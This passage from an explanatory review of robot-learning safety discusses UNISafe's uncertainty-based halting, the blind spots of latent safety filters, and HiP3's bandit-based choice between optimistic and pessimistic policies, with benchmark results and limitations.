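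The uncertainty measure also affected safety. In a simulated car task whose training data contained no failures, 97% of test runs stayed safe with UNISafe's measure, 94% with the variance of the networks' mean predictions, and 79% with the largest predicted variance, which is MOPO's penalty. In a related car task, including disagreement no longer helped once the data contained enough examples of failure.

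The evidence for the halt itself is a few examples. The Jenga arm kept working when the target block changed colour and halted when the scene looked very different from the training images. Seo and colleagues give no rates for missed or unnecessary halts. A fixed arm can usually hold its position safely, which a hopper cannot.

UNISafe assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbance occurs, so it isn't designed to handle a shove. Its networks can also agree on a wrong prediction. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) notes that if the compressed image omits the detail that makes a state dangerous, the filter can receive the same input for a safe state and an unsafe one, and so make the same decision for both.

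### Choosing the degree of pessimism after deployment

MOPO fixes its penalty weight before deployment, although the best weight may depend on conditions the robot meets later. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defers this choice with HiP3, a method that trains a pool of policies offline, ranging from ones that maximize predicted reward to ones that minimize uncertainty. In the paper's motivating experiment, the most pessimistic policy did best when the task stayed the same, and the most optimistic did best when the dynamics and rewards changed.

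HiP3 then trains online for another 100,000 steps, selecting a policy at each step. The selector is a contextual bandit, which learns which option gives the most reward in each situation. Only the selected policy acts and is updated. On novel versions of the 12 D4RL tasks, with altered gravity, friction, noise and rewards, HiP3 averaged 77.3. The next best method in the main comparison, MBPO trained online from scratch, averaged 59.4. On the unchanged tasks, HiP3 averaged 88.6 and MBPO 71.9. The selector switched between policies, using the most common one for an average of 42% of steps in the novel tasks.

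HiP3 also chose which candidates to keep by running them in the new environment beforehand. Estimating their returns from data instead lowered the average on four of the novel tasks only from 82.1 to 78.4.

This selection is not a safety check. The bandit learns from the immediate reward of each step, so in the leaning state it could favour a policy that lunges for 3 points over one that hops for 2, even if the lunge ends in a fall. Later updates to the lunging policy could correct this, but only after the hopper has fallen. The bandit also adds a bonus for policies it has rarely tried in similar states, which encourages experimenting in unfamiliar situations, where a safety monitor would intervene. HiP3's performance still drops at the start of online training, which on a physical robot could mean damaging falls.
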